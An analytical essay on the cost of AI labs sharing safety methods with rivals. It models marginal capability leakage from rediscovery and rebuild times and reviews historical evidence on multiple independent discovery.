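# Would rivals have found it anyway? Independent rediscovery and the real cost of sharing AI safety methods

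## What leaks when a safety method is shared

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system behave as people intend, keeping it from causing harm or being misused, or helping people understand and monitor it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides AI safety research into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting malicious use or hidden functions in a model), alignment (making the model less dishonest or power-seeking) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the society around it).

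OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable models develop many safety methods themselves while competing for the same customers. When one of them shares a method, the others can build safer systems. They may also build more powerful ones, because some safety methods improve a model's general capabilities. That extra power should count less against sharing if the competitors would soon have had the method anyway.

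### One method, two effects

A capability externality is the gain in a model's usefulness or power that a safety method brings as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe two ways a researcher might raise a model's score on a safety measure. One change improves only that score. The other also makes the model better at ordinary tasks, which makes its effect on overall safety harder to judge. A smarter model avoids more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

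Training on human feedback is the standard example. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. Last, the researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model.

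On a test of truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where it should have used only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

InstructGPT was also a far better product. On the kind of prompts OpenAI's customers sent, the contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, the training improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that "users prefer smarter models", so training a model to satisfy its users can amount to training it to be more capable. Researchers dispute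 how much the method sped up the industry as a whole, but OpenAI's own measurements clearly show the side effect.

Other safety methods make a model less capable. Even InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. Some methods have little effect either way. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a system flags unfamiliar inputs, and say researchers can improve it without making the model much more capable.

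These cases are hard to tell apart. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of the tests researchers use to measure safety, found that scores on some of them closely track general capability, so a method can look like a safety advance when it has mostly made the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on capability as well as safety. A developer also needs both measurements before it can say what a rival would gain.

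The safety methods most worth sharing are also among the most likely to leak capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes in its discussion of the "safety tax" that developers are more willing to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to install and barely reduces performance. If a method improves performance, its safety tax is negative and rivals have their own reason to use it, so the safety benefit and the added capability both spread quickly.

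### Why competitors share at all

A company would not normally give a rival something that improves the rival's product. The main reason to share a safety method is that a serious accident or misuse at one laboratory could harm everyone, including the company that shared it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how carefully each of them trains its models, inspects them and holds them back when something looks wrong. On that view, a safety method that one company keeps to itself protects only that company's models.

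Labs also have more self-interested reasons to share safety methods. Anthropic has long said it wants a "race to the top", which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes as getting AI companies to compete on safety. Labs can also learn from an exchange. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that labs testing each other's models can catch blind spots that only one of them has.

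The benefit of sharing can also last, because safety knowledge gained now continues to protect later, stronger models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes this in its model of how fast AI should advance, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The benefit of sharing is therefore about as uncertain as the harm.

Cooperation of this kind picked up in the autumn of 2026. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies had been in contact about safety for several weeks. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch a joint standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

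### Gross and marginal leakage

Take two labs and one method. Lab A has found a safety technique that also makes its models better at writing software. Lab B has not found it. Lab A publishes, and Lab B starts using the technique. Suppose the technique stays useful for five years before something better replaces it, that it is worth the same to Lab B in every month of those five years, and that Lab B can put it to work at once. (In practice a rival needs some time to rebuild a disclosed method in its own systems, which shrinks the numbers below.)

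Gross leakage is all the capability a rival gains from a shared method, assuming the rival would never have gained that capability otherwise. For Lab B, that is sixty months of being better at writing software.

But Lab B has its own researchers. If they would have found the technique in three months, publication gave Lab B the technique only three months early. If they would have needed three years, publication gave it the technique three years early. Marginal leakage is the part of the rival's gain that comes from having the method earlier than it would have without the disclosure. It is 5% of gross leakage in the three-month case and 60% in the three-year case, even though the method, the publication and the rival's use of the method are the same in both.

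The reasoning goes back at least to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it. They call it "counterfactual possession" when a would-be attacker would get the knowledge even if the researchers didn't publish it. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in another research group's paper. The likelier any of this is, the less harm the original publication does, although Shevlane and Dafoe object to researchers using the expectation that someone else will publish as an excuse to publish themselves.

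Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that published research most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Although they were writing about attackers, their argument also applies to competing labs. It suggests that a developer worried about leakage should focus less on its strongest competitor, which may be weeks from the same idea, than on competent followers that are years from it.

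A developer that refuses to publish because a rival would get the whole capability gain is counting gross leakage, which overstates the effect of publishing whenever the rival had any chance of finding the method independently. Developers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the leakage because rivals would "have found it anyway". This assumes that marginal leakage is nearly zero, usually without having checked.

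### What form the sharing takes, and who receives it

The least a developer can share is the fact that it has achieved or found something, with no technical detail. Even this can speed up a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a lab that publishes only proof of a dangerous capability. Dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival infers that the lab is probably ahead. The proof of danger makes rushing look riskier to the rival, but the inferred lead makes catching up look more valuable. If the second effect is strong enough, the rival sometimes makes its next research investment sooner.

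This is theory, and Ding says public records cannot show whether any particular warning changed a competitor's schedule. He gives one case of a lab reacting merely to news of progress. OpenAI says it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumors gave OpenAI no technique and affected only where it directed its researchers, but that alone can shorten the time a rival takes to find something.

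A published paper reveals more, though how much more varies widely. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a range from basic results and insights, through detailed results, code and datasets, to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Each addition makes the work usable by less skilled readers. The two also warn that withholding the code protects less than it seems to, because a publication often prompts other people to do the work that makes the results easy to apply.

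Labs can also exchange methods privately. Felstead's examples of exchange include joint testing, reports of safety incidents, pooled computing power and direct sharing of alignment methods. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but it covered only models already released to the public, possibly because the companies feared trouble with competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions that deeper collaboration could involve technical data, research findings and access to unreleased models. Sharing these privately might pass on more capability than any paper, though to far fewer people.

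The recipient matters as much as the form. A domestic competitor works under the same laws as the sharer, and those laws can restrict sharing. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let US AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. Claims Journal also reported, however, that OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. Sharing with a foreign rival raises national security questions as well as commercial ones. Publication is irreversible and reaches both kinds of rival, along with every competent follower in the Goldilocks zone.

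### Which areas carry the risk: the Oxford study

The most detailed assessment of sharing with foreign rivals is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), by a large group of researchers, many of them at the University of Oxford. It starts from a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons themselves.

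The group then looked for parts of AI safety with the same property. They judged four areas against four risks. Two of the risks concern capability. Joint work could advance the world's most capable AI, and it could help the rival catch up with the leader.

| Area of cooperation | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harmful action |
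|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (written best practices and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computing power and research software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
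| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safe it is) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification and protocols come out best because they mostly confirm or write down what both sides already know. Evaluations score worse because testers need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and those techniques work just as well in a product. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which markedly improved language models' results on many tasks. It is valuable in evaluations, and some developers now build it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues also argue that any one contribution to infrastructure may matter little because so much already exists, but this argument about marginal leakage doesn't consider how soon rivals would have built the same thing.

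These ratings are based on expert judgment rather than measurement. The four rated areas also exclude alignment training, where the problem is sharpest, even though Bucknall and colleagues give training on human feedback as their example of a safety technique with a capability externality. Nor do they estimate how long a rival would take to develop any of these techniques independently. A lab deciding whether to publish a new training method can learn from the study that the method belongs to a risky kind, but not whether publishing would put a competitor three months or three years ahead of where it would have been.

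The gap is how much sooner a rival uses a safety method because its developer disclosed it. The developer has to estimate the gap before publishing, while the rival's research is still secret. After publication, nobody can observe when the rival would have started using the method without the disclosure.

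## Calculating marginal leakage

A developer can still calculate the size of the gap under stated assumptions. It depends on two waiting times, both measured in months from the day of disclosure. The rediscovery time, T, is how long the rival would take to get the method working if the developer kept it secret. The reimplementation time, R, is how long the rival would take to get the disclosed method working in its own systems. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly even after explaining it freely.

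*Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, an online essay on scientific progress, draws a similar distinction between a discovery's influence and its effect on timing. Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774, so Scheele brought a hugely influential discovery forward by perhaps two years. Richard Montague, who brought tools from logic into the study of meaning in language, probably made a bigger difference to timing. According to the essay, probably no one else would have done this for a long time.

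The inputs in the calculations below are all illustrative round numbers. They make the arithmetic easy to check and don't describe any real lab.

### The gap formula

Without disclosure, the rival has the method at T. With disclosure, it has the method at T or R, whichever comes first, because its own researchers might finish their version before its engineers have rebuilt the published one. The gap is the difference between those two dates:

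gap = T − R if T is longer than R, and zero otherwise.

If the rival would have needed nine months to find the method and needs two to rebuild it, the gap is seven months. If it would have found the method in two months and needs three to rebuild it, the gap is zero, and the publication made no difference to that rival.

The developer doesn't know T, so it has to average over the values T might take. The simplest assumption is that a rival without the method has the same chance of obtaining it every month, called the rediscovery rate, λ. Economists have long made this assumption about competing inventors. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces it to the first models of patent races, by Loury (1979) and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in which each firm succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the firm invests more.

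With a constant rate, the average value of T is 1/λ. A mean of 12 months gives a λ of 1/12, or roughly an 8% chance in any given month. The chance that the rival still lacks the method after t months is e^(−λt). Because the rate is constant, a rival that has searched for six months without success can expect to wait as long from now as one that starts today.

That last property makes the expected gap easy to derive. The chance that the rival would still lack the method at R, when it could have finished rebuilding the disclosed version, is e^(−λR). If it would still lack the method then, its average remaining wait is 1/λ, and all of that wait counts towards the gap. If it would already have the method, the gap is zero. Multiplying the chance by the wait gives:

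expected gap = e^(−λR) / λ

Integrating e^(−λt) from R onwards gives the same answer. The integral adds up the chance, at every moment after R, that the rival would still have lacked the method.

| Mean rediscovery time (months) | Reimplementation time (months) | Chance the rival would still lack the method at R | Expected gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 92% | 11.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 72% | 2.15 |
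| 3 | 3 | 37% | 1.10 |

The bottom row shows why a developer can't just subtract one average from the other. The rival needs three months on average to find the method and three months to copy it, so subtraction gives zero, but disclosure can still save the rival time. In 37% of cases it would still be searching when the copy was ready, and in those cases it would have searched for another three months on average.

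The formula also assumes that the rival doesn't have the method yet. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival already has it and has kept quiet, the developer should multiply the expected gap by 0.7, which would reduce the 2.15 months in the middle row to about 1.5.

### From months to a cost

The developer converts the gap into a cost by multiplying it by what the capability is worth to the rival per month. Suppose the method is worth $5 million a month and takes the rival one month to rebuild. Marginal leakage is then about $55 million if the mean rediscovery time is 12 months, and $10.7 million if it is three months. If the method stays useful for five years, the rival gets 59 months of use after rebuilding it, so gross leakage is $295 million in both cases. Marginal leakage is therefore about 19% of gross leakage in the slower case and under 4% in the faster one.

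A developer that worries more about accidents than about lost customers can use its estimate of the added danger per month instead of a monetary value. Either way, the product measures only the downside of sharing, which the developer still has to weigh against the safety benefit.

If several rivals would read the disclosure, each has its own T and R, and the developer adds up the costs. This sum can look quite different from what the developer would guess by thinking about its closest competitor. Take a method with a useful life of five years, and count only the months within that life:

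- A leading lab would find the method in three months on average and could rebuild it in one. Its expected gap is 2.15 months.
- A competent follower would need three years on average to find it and three months to rebuild it. Its expected gap is about 26 months.
- A weak actor would need ten years on average to find it and four years to rebuild it. Its expected gap is under 8 months, because the method is nearly obsolete by the time the actor can use it.

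These numbers illustrate the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, which changes with the kind of knowledge. In what they call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. Independent discovery is then too unlikely to matter, and even the leading lab might gain almost the full five years. In the "script kiddie" case, almost anyone can easily apply what is disclosed. If the weak actor above could get the method running in one month instead of four years, its expected gap would rise from under 8 months to about 46 months.

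### Several routes to the same method

So far T has covered only one way a rival could get the method. The rival might discover it, read about it in someone else's paper, or learn it through a leak, such as when an employee changes jobs.

If each route has a constant rate and the routes are independent, the developer can add the rates. The rival still lacks the method at time t only if every route has failed so far, and the chance of that is the product of each route's chance of failing. For two routes with rates a and b, the product is e^(−at) × e^(−bt) = e^(−(a+b)t).

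Suppose that, on average, the rival would need 12 months to find the method itself, a third party would take 12 months to publish it, and a leak would take 24 months. The monthly rates are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/24, which add up to 5/24, so the mean rediscovery time falls from 12 months to 4.8, even though no single route averages less than 12 months. With a one-month rebuild, the expected gap drops from 11.0 months to 3.9.

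This is slightly too low, because a rival that learns of the method from a paper or a leak still has to rebuild it. Only the rival's own discovery can beat the rebuild. The developer can correct for this by using the rival's own rate in the top half of the formula and the total rate in the bottom half:

expected gap = e^(−own rate × R) / total rate

In the example this gives 4.4 months. The correction is small when R is one month, but it grows with R.

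Adding rates can also make rediscovery look faster than it is if the searchers interfere with one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economic model of research, includes "congestion", meaning each firm's discovery rate falls as more firms join the search. The total rate still rises with every new firm, but by less than it would without congestion. If congestion grew with the square root of the number of firms, four firms would make discoveries only twice as fast as one. A developer that estimated how fast each lab would find a method if it searched alone, then added those rates, would overestimate the total rate and underestimate the gap.

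The rates depend on what the developer compares disclosure with, which so far has been complete silence. Announcing a result while withholding the method might raise the rival's own rate, since the rival in Ding's model sometimes speeds up after a warning without technical detail.

Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to relying on someone else to publish also applies to counting the third party's rate. They want researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If five labs each expect another to publish soon, each can calculate that its own paper would do little harm, and all five may publish something that none of them would have wanted everyone to publish. In the example, leaving out the third party's rate raises the expected gap from 4.4 months to 7.4. A developer should know which figure it is using, because the lower one better predicts what one publication would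 change, while the higher one suits choosing a rule for others to follow too.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

A developer will rarely know λ with confidence, and this uncertainty has a surprisingly large effect on the answer. Suppose R is one month, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival is working along the same lines and would find the method in two months on average. The developer puts the remaining 20% on the rival looking somewhere else and needing 24 months on average.

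The expected gap is 1.2 months in the fast case and 23.0 months in the slow case. The probability-weighted average is 0.97 + 4.60, or about 5.6 months. Over four fifths of that total comes from the slow case, which the developer considers unlikely.

The claim that a rival "would probably have found it within weeks" can be true and still be a poor guide to marginal leakage. In this example, the rival is slightly more likely than not to get the method within two months. A developer that considered only that likely case would estimate the gap at 1.2 months, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

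Averaging the two rates is a subtler mistake. The weighted average of 1/2 and 1/24 per month is about 0.41, which corresponds to a mean rediscovery time of 2.4 months, and the formula then gives a gap of 1.6 months. The average rate is misleading because the high rate dominates it, but most of the expected gap comes from the long wait. The developer should calculate the gap separately for each rate it considers possible, then average the gaps.

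The example also suggests that a developer looking for evidence about λ should spend most of its effort on whether the rival might be missing the idea altogether. Learning that the fast case would take one month instead of two would reduce the expected gap only from 5.6 months to 4.9. If the developer learned enough to cut the chance of the slow case from 20% to 5%, the gap would fall to 2.3 months.

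Time provides some of that evidence. Suppose the developer keeps the method secret for six months and somehow knows that the rival still doesn't have it. A fast rival would very likely have found it by then, so the chance that this is the slow case rises from 20% to about 80%. The expected gap from publishing at that point is 18.6 months, more than three times what it was at the start. The method is the same, but the rival's failure to find it shows that it was harder to find than the developer had thought. (In reality a rival might have the method and say nothing, so silence alone is much weaker evidence than this.)

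### Where the assumptions fail

The rate isn't always constant in real research, though assuming so is convenient. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on valuing research, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes conditions that come close to producing a constant rate, in which effort on a problem grows exponentially and nobody knows how hard the problem is. If each doubling of total effort is equally likely to solve the problem, then each year has the same chance of bringing the solution, at least up to some limit.

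That chance is a forecast made today, though. If several years pass without a solution, fewer possibilities remain, so the chance of success in the next year rises. When the rate rises like this, the formula overstates the gap. Suppose T is equally likely to fall at any point in the next six months. Its mean is still three months, but with a three-month rebuild the expected gap is 0.75 months instead of 1.10. The error is worse if the developer bases λ on the rival's current rate and the rival is about to hire more researchers, because the assumed mean is then too long as well.

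The rate can also fall. Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, and a lab may move its people to other work when those ideas fail. The formula then understates the gap. I would worry about this error more than the other one, because a rival that has stopped looking might never have found the method.

The formula also treats every month of use as equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt explicitly makes a similar assumption, that a solution's value in a given year doesn't depend on how long people have had it. In AI, a method often loses value as better ones replace it. If the value shrinks by a steady percentage each month, the developer can add the rate of decline to λ, because obsolescence ends the rival's advantage just as rediscovery does. For example, if the mean rediscovery time is 24 months, the rebuild takes one month, and the method loses value at a rate of 1/24 a month,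 the expected gap of 23 months is worth only about 11 months at the starting value. Using the starting value throughout would roughly double the developer's estimate of the leakage.

The value can rise instead, for example if extra capability becomes more dangerous as AI systems approach some critical level. The developer then subtracts the growth rate from λ. With a mean rediscovery time of 12 months and a value that grows by 4% a month, the expected loss equals about 22 months at today's value, twice what the basic formula gives. If the value grows faster than λ, most of the total comes from the unlikely cases in which the rival would have taken years, and the total is finite only because the method's useful life ends.

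### Compounding

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the argument that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work. It warns that the downsides are "much higher than they may appear". Compounding could be one reason. The basic formula covers only the period before T, when the rival would have had the method anyway, but if the method speeds up research, the rival keeps the extra progress after T.

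Suppose the method makes the rival's research 10% faster. If rediscovery takes 12 months on average and rebuilding the method after disclosure takes one month, the rival gets the method about 11 months early and makes about 1.1 months of extra progress in that time. Without disclosure, the rival would reach the same speed once it rediscovered the method, but it would still be about 1.1 months behind where disclosure would have put it.

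That lead doesn't necessarily grow. If the rival's pace depends only on how advanced its systems already are, a 1.1-month lead means it reaches every later milestone 1.1 months early. This is true even if progress is exponential, although the resulting difference in capability grows over time. The lead shrinks if later progress has to wait for something with its own schedule, such as a new generation of chips, and it grows if early success attracts investment that would not otherwise have come.

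Leakage can also compound through later discoveries. If two further methods build on the first, the rival also reaches each 2.15 months sooner, and all three are worth the same per month, the total leakage is three times the basic estimate. That is close to a worst case, since the rival might have reached the later methods by another path.

Disclosure also saves the rival the work of finding the method. Cotton-Barratt counts this saving separately in his model, because people who would have solved the problem can now do something else. He thinks it will rarely change the value of worthwhile research by more than a factor of two. A rival close to the answer has little work left to save, while one about to spend a year on the problem gets most of that year back. A commenter on *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* points out that the duplicated work isn't entirely wasted, because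 a group that nearly made a discovery understands it quickly and can build on it. Such a rival would have a short R as well as a short T, and might be the first to make the next discovery.

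## What the history of multiple discovery shows

Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours when he filed his telephone patent in February 1876. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) describes this and many other close races. Historians and sociologists have collected such cases for over a century, and many of them concluded that most discoveries would have happened without the people who made them. Even if they are right, losing the first discoverer would have caused only a short delay only when a second was close behind. The historical record is good evidence that second discoverers exist, but much weaker evidence of how long they would have taken.

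### Discoveries "in the air"

A multiple is a discovery that two or more parties make independently, and a singleton is one that only one party makes. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is.

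The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators work on the problem. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes Merton's hypothesis that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". On this view, many discoveries that appear to have been made only once would have been made by others too if early publication had not cut their work short.

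The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compiled the largest list of multiple discoveries, which has 1,434 entries. He spent a decade searching for them manually, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025).

Merton thought other people would eventually make the same discoveries as a genius, but that it would take a considerable number of them, each finding a part. He also warned that if funders cut "wasteful" duplicate grants, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many competent researchers must work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely. Merton's warning applies to AI, where only a few companies can do some kinds of research.

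### The Poisson model

Chance alone would produce some multiple discoveries. If people make a discovery independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of any number of discoverers from the average number alone. When the average is μ, the probability of exactly k discoverers is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!.

Suppose μ is 1. Then there is a 37% chance that nobody makes a given discovery, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. So 63% of possible discoveries get made, and about 42% of those are multiples.

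A developer deciding whether to publish has already made the discovery, so it should use the chance that no one else makes it, which is 37%. The other discoverers are independent of the developer, so their average number is still 1 and the chance that there are none is e^(−1). This is lower than the 58% of discoveries that are singletons because counting by discoverer counts each multiple more than once.

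| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Multiples, as a share of discoveries made | Chance that a given discoverer is the only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 61% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |
| 4.6 | 95% | 1% |

The right-hand column also gives the chance that nobody makes a given discovery. At an average of 1, historians could find many multiples even though more than a third of possible discoveries went unmade. The chance that a discovery is made reaches 99% only when μ is about 4.6, and about 95% of discoveries would then be multiples.

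The model also doesn't specify the length of the period over which discoverers are counted. If an average of one rival would make the same discovery in a year, the rediscovery rate λ is 1/12 per month, and with a one-month rebuild the expected gap is 11 months. If an average of one would make it in ten years, λ is 1/120 per month and the expected gap is 119 months. The chance that no rival makes the discovery within the period is 37% in both cases.

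### A citation test of inevitability

Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's claim without collecting cases by hand. They used the disruption index, which compares how later papers cite a given paper and the older work in its reference list:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the given paper, Nⱼ the number that cite both it and its references, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. When D is close to 1, later authors have largely stopped citing the earlier work. Li and colleagues argue that a paper with a high D has mostly displaced one predecessor, its most-cited reference. Papers that displace the same predecessor count as a multiple.

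One example is the structure of DNA. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick's double helix replaced an incorrect triple helix that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had proposed. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling also rejected the triple helix that year. In another example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in a new mathematical form.

Li and colleagues' main test used 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. Under a Poisson model with an average of 1, only about one possible discovery in 1,700 would have six or more discoverers. The actual distribution had a long tail, with large groups much more common than the model predicts. Merton's list, Simonton's list and a set of 880 cases from a database of protein structures had the same shape.

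This is good evidence against a Poisson model with a single average for every discovery. Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, which doesn't follow. A long tail could arise simply because some problems attract far more searchers than others. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half have 0.1. The overall average is still 1, but a discoverer in the crowded half has a 15% chance of being the only one to make that discovery, compared with 90% in the neglected half. Nobody makes 53% of the possible discoveries, compared with 37% if every discovery had an average of 1. So for a given average, unequal attention makes discovery less likely overall.

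The papers might also not be independent. Li and colleagues write that multiple discoveries "are not independent". If a group is large because early papers inspired later ones, its size is evidence of how ideas spread, but weak evidence of what would have happened without the first paper. Even the DNA example has this problem, since Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick finished their model.

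Sharing a displaced reference also doesn't prove that two papers made the same discovery. Li and colleagues show that a high-D paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance, but these fields are as broad as molecular biology. Two molecular biologists can build on the same paper to solve quite different problems.

The index also misses some real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, every later paper that cites both counts as relying on older work. In the extreme case, that one citation changes D from 1 to −1. They developed an alternative measure based on the whole citation network and examined the ten landmark papers on which it disagreed most with the disruption index. All ten were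 part of either a simultaneous discovery or a discovery that its authors had split between two papers.

Errors in both directions make it hard to say how many multiples a better measure would find. No dataset of published discoveries can show that discovery was inevitable, because such datasets leave out everything nobody found. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on technological change, argues that convincing proof would require running history again and getting the same result. Li and colleagues also accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect when a breakthrough happens, and that timing is what a developer estimating a gap needs to know.

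### Counting from a complete list

Ogburn and Thomas, Merton, and Simonton all searched for multiple discoveries, so their lists can't show how often they occur. Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and gathers studies that start from a broader population of research. Potter made his own estimate by taking about 190 historically important inventions from between 1800 and 1970 and looking for rivals to each.

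| Starting point | What counts as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970 | A plausible earlier description, a serious rival effort or a rival success | 55% |
| The same inventions | Two or more successes or near-successes | 38% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduce the term in the same year | 5.6% |
| Scientists' current projects, surveyed in 1966 | Someone else publishes the result first | About 2.5% |
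| US patents, 1998–2014 | A formal dispute over who invented it first | 0.02% |

Different definitions explain part of this wide range. A patent dispute requires two parties to file for substantially the same invention, and many rivals never file. The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, because one author could introduce a term in two papers. The 1966 figure is Clancy's extrapolation from a survey in which 1.2% of scientists said someone had beaten them to their current project. He doubled that percentage, assuming the scientists were halfway through their projects.

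Importance probably explains more, since problems that obviously matter attract more people. Potter's 38% is close to what the Poisson model gives at an average of 1, but it describes inventions that changed history. In structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures that more than one team found averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

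Some of the difference may arise because historians look harder for the forgotten rivals of famous inventors. Potter notes that historians mostly don't write about less important inventions. He also had to judge whether rivals were independent. For example, Thomas Hancock and Charles Goodyear both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after studying a sample of Goodyear's rubber, which is closer to fast copying than to rediscovery.

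### Races in the Protein Data Bank

Scientists often abandon a project when someone else publishes first, leaving no published record of their work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found a field where many of these scientists can be identified.

Journals require structural biologists to upload a structure to the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive, before publishing it. The archive records the deposit date but hides the data until the release date, usually two to six months later, at about the time of publication. Two teams are in a race if each deposits the same structure before the other's is released. In that case, both teams had finished the work, and neither could have copied the other's deposit. The field also suits the study of multiple discovery because a protein has one correct structure, so it is fairly easy to tell when two teams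 have found the same thing.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the data, or 5%. Winners and losers were hard to predict, and teams from low-ranked institutions sometimes beat teams from high-ranked ones.

Being scooped, or having a rival publish first, does less damage than scientists expect. Hill and Stein found that scooped projects were 2.6% less likely to be published and received 21% fewer citations, which left them with 44% of the two projects' combined citations. The split depended on reputation. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

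They also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate their chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average estimate was 27%, but the actual rate in the data was 3%, which is lower than the 5% because a project in a race can also win it. The scientists overestimated the harm of being scooped too, expecting a 59% loss of citations.

So structural biologists, who work in a competitive field, overestimated the chance of an imminent rival about ninefold. If AI researchers share that tendency, a lab that asks its staff how close the competition is will overestimate the rediscovery rate and therefore underestimate marginal leakage. AI researchers may not share it, because a frontier lab has a few well-known rivals, while a structural biologist could lose to any of hundreds of teams.

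### From late races to long waits

When a discovery involved a late-stage race, a second team would almost certainly have had the result within months. In the other 95% of projects, no rival finished within the same few months, but we can't tell whether one was a year behind, five years behind, or had never started.

Clancy extends the percentages anyway, as a deliberately rough exercise. If there is a constant 2–3% chance each year that someone else would publish a given idea, the chance that nobody would publish it in the next 20 years is 54–67%. He concludes that most papers, if erased from history, might well have no replacement within two decades.

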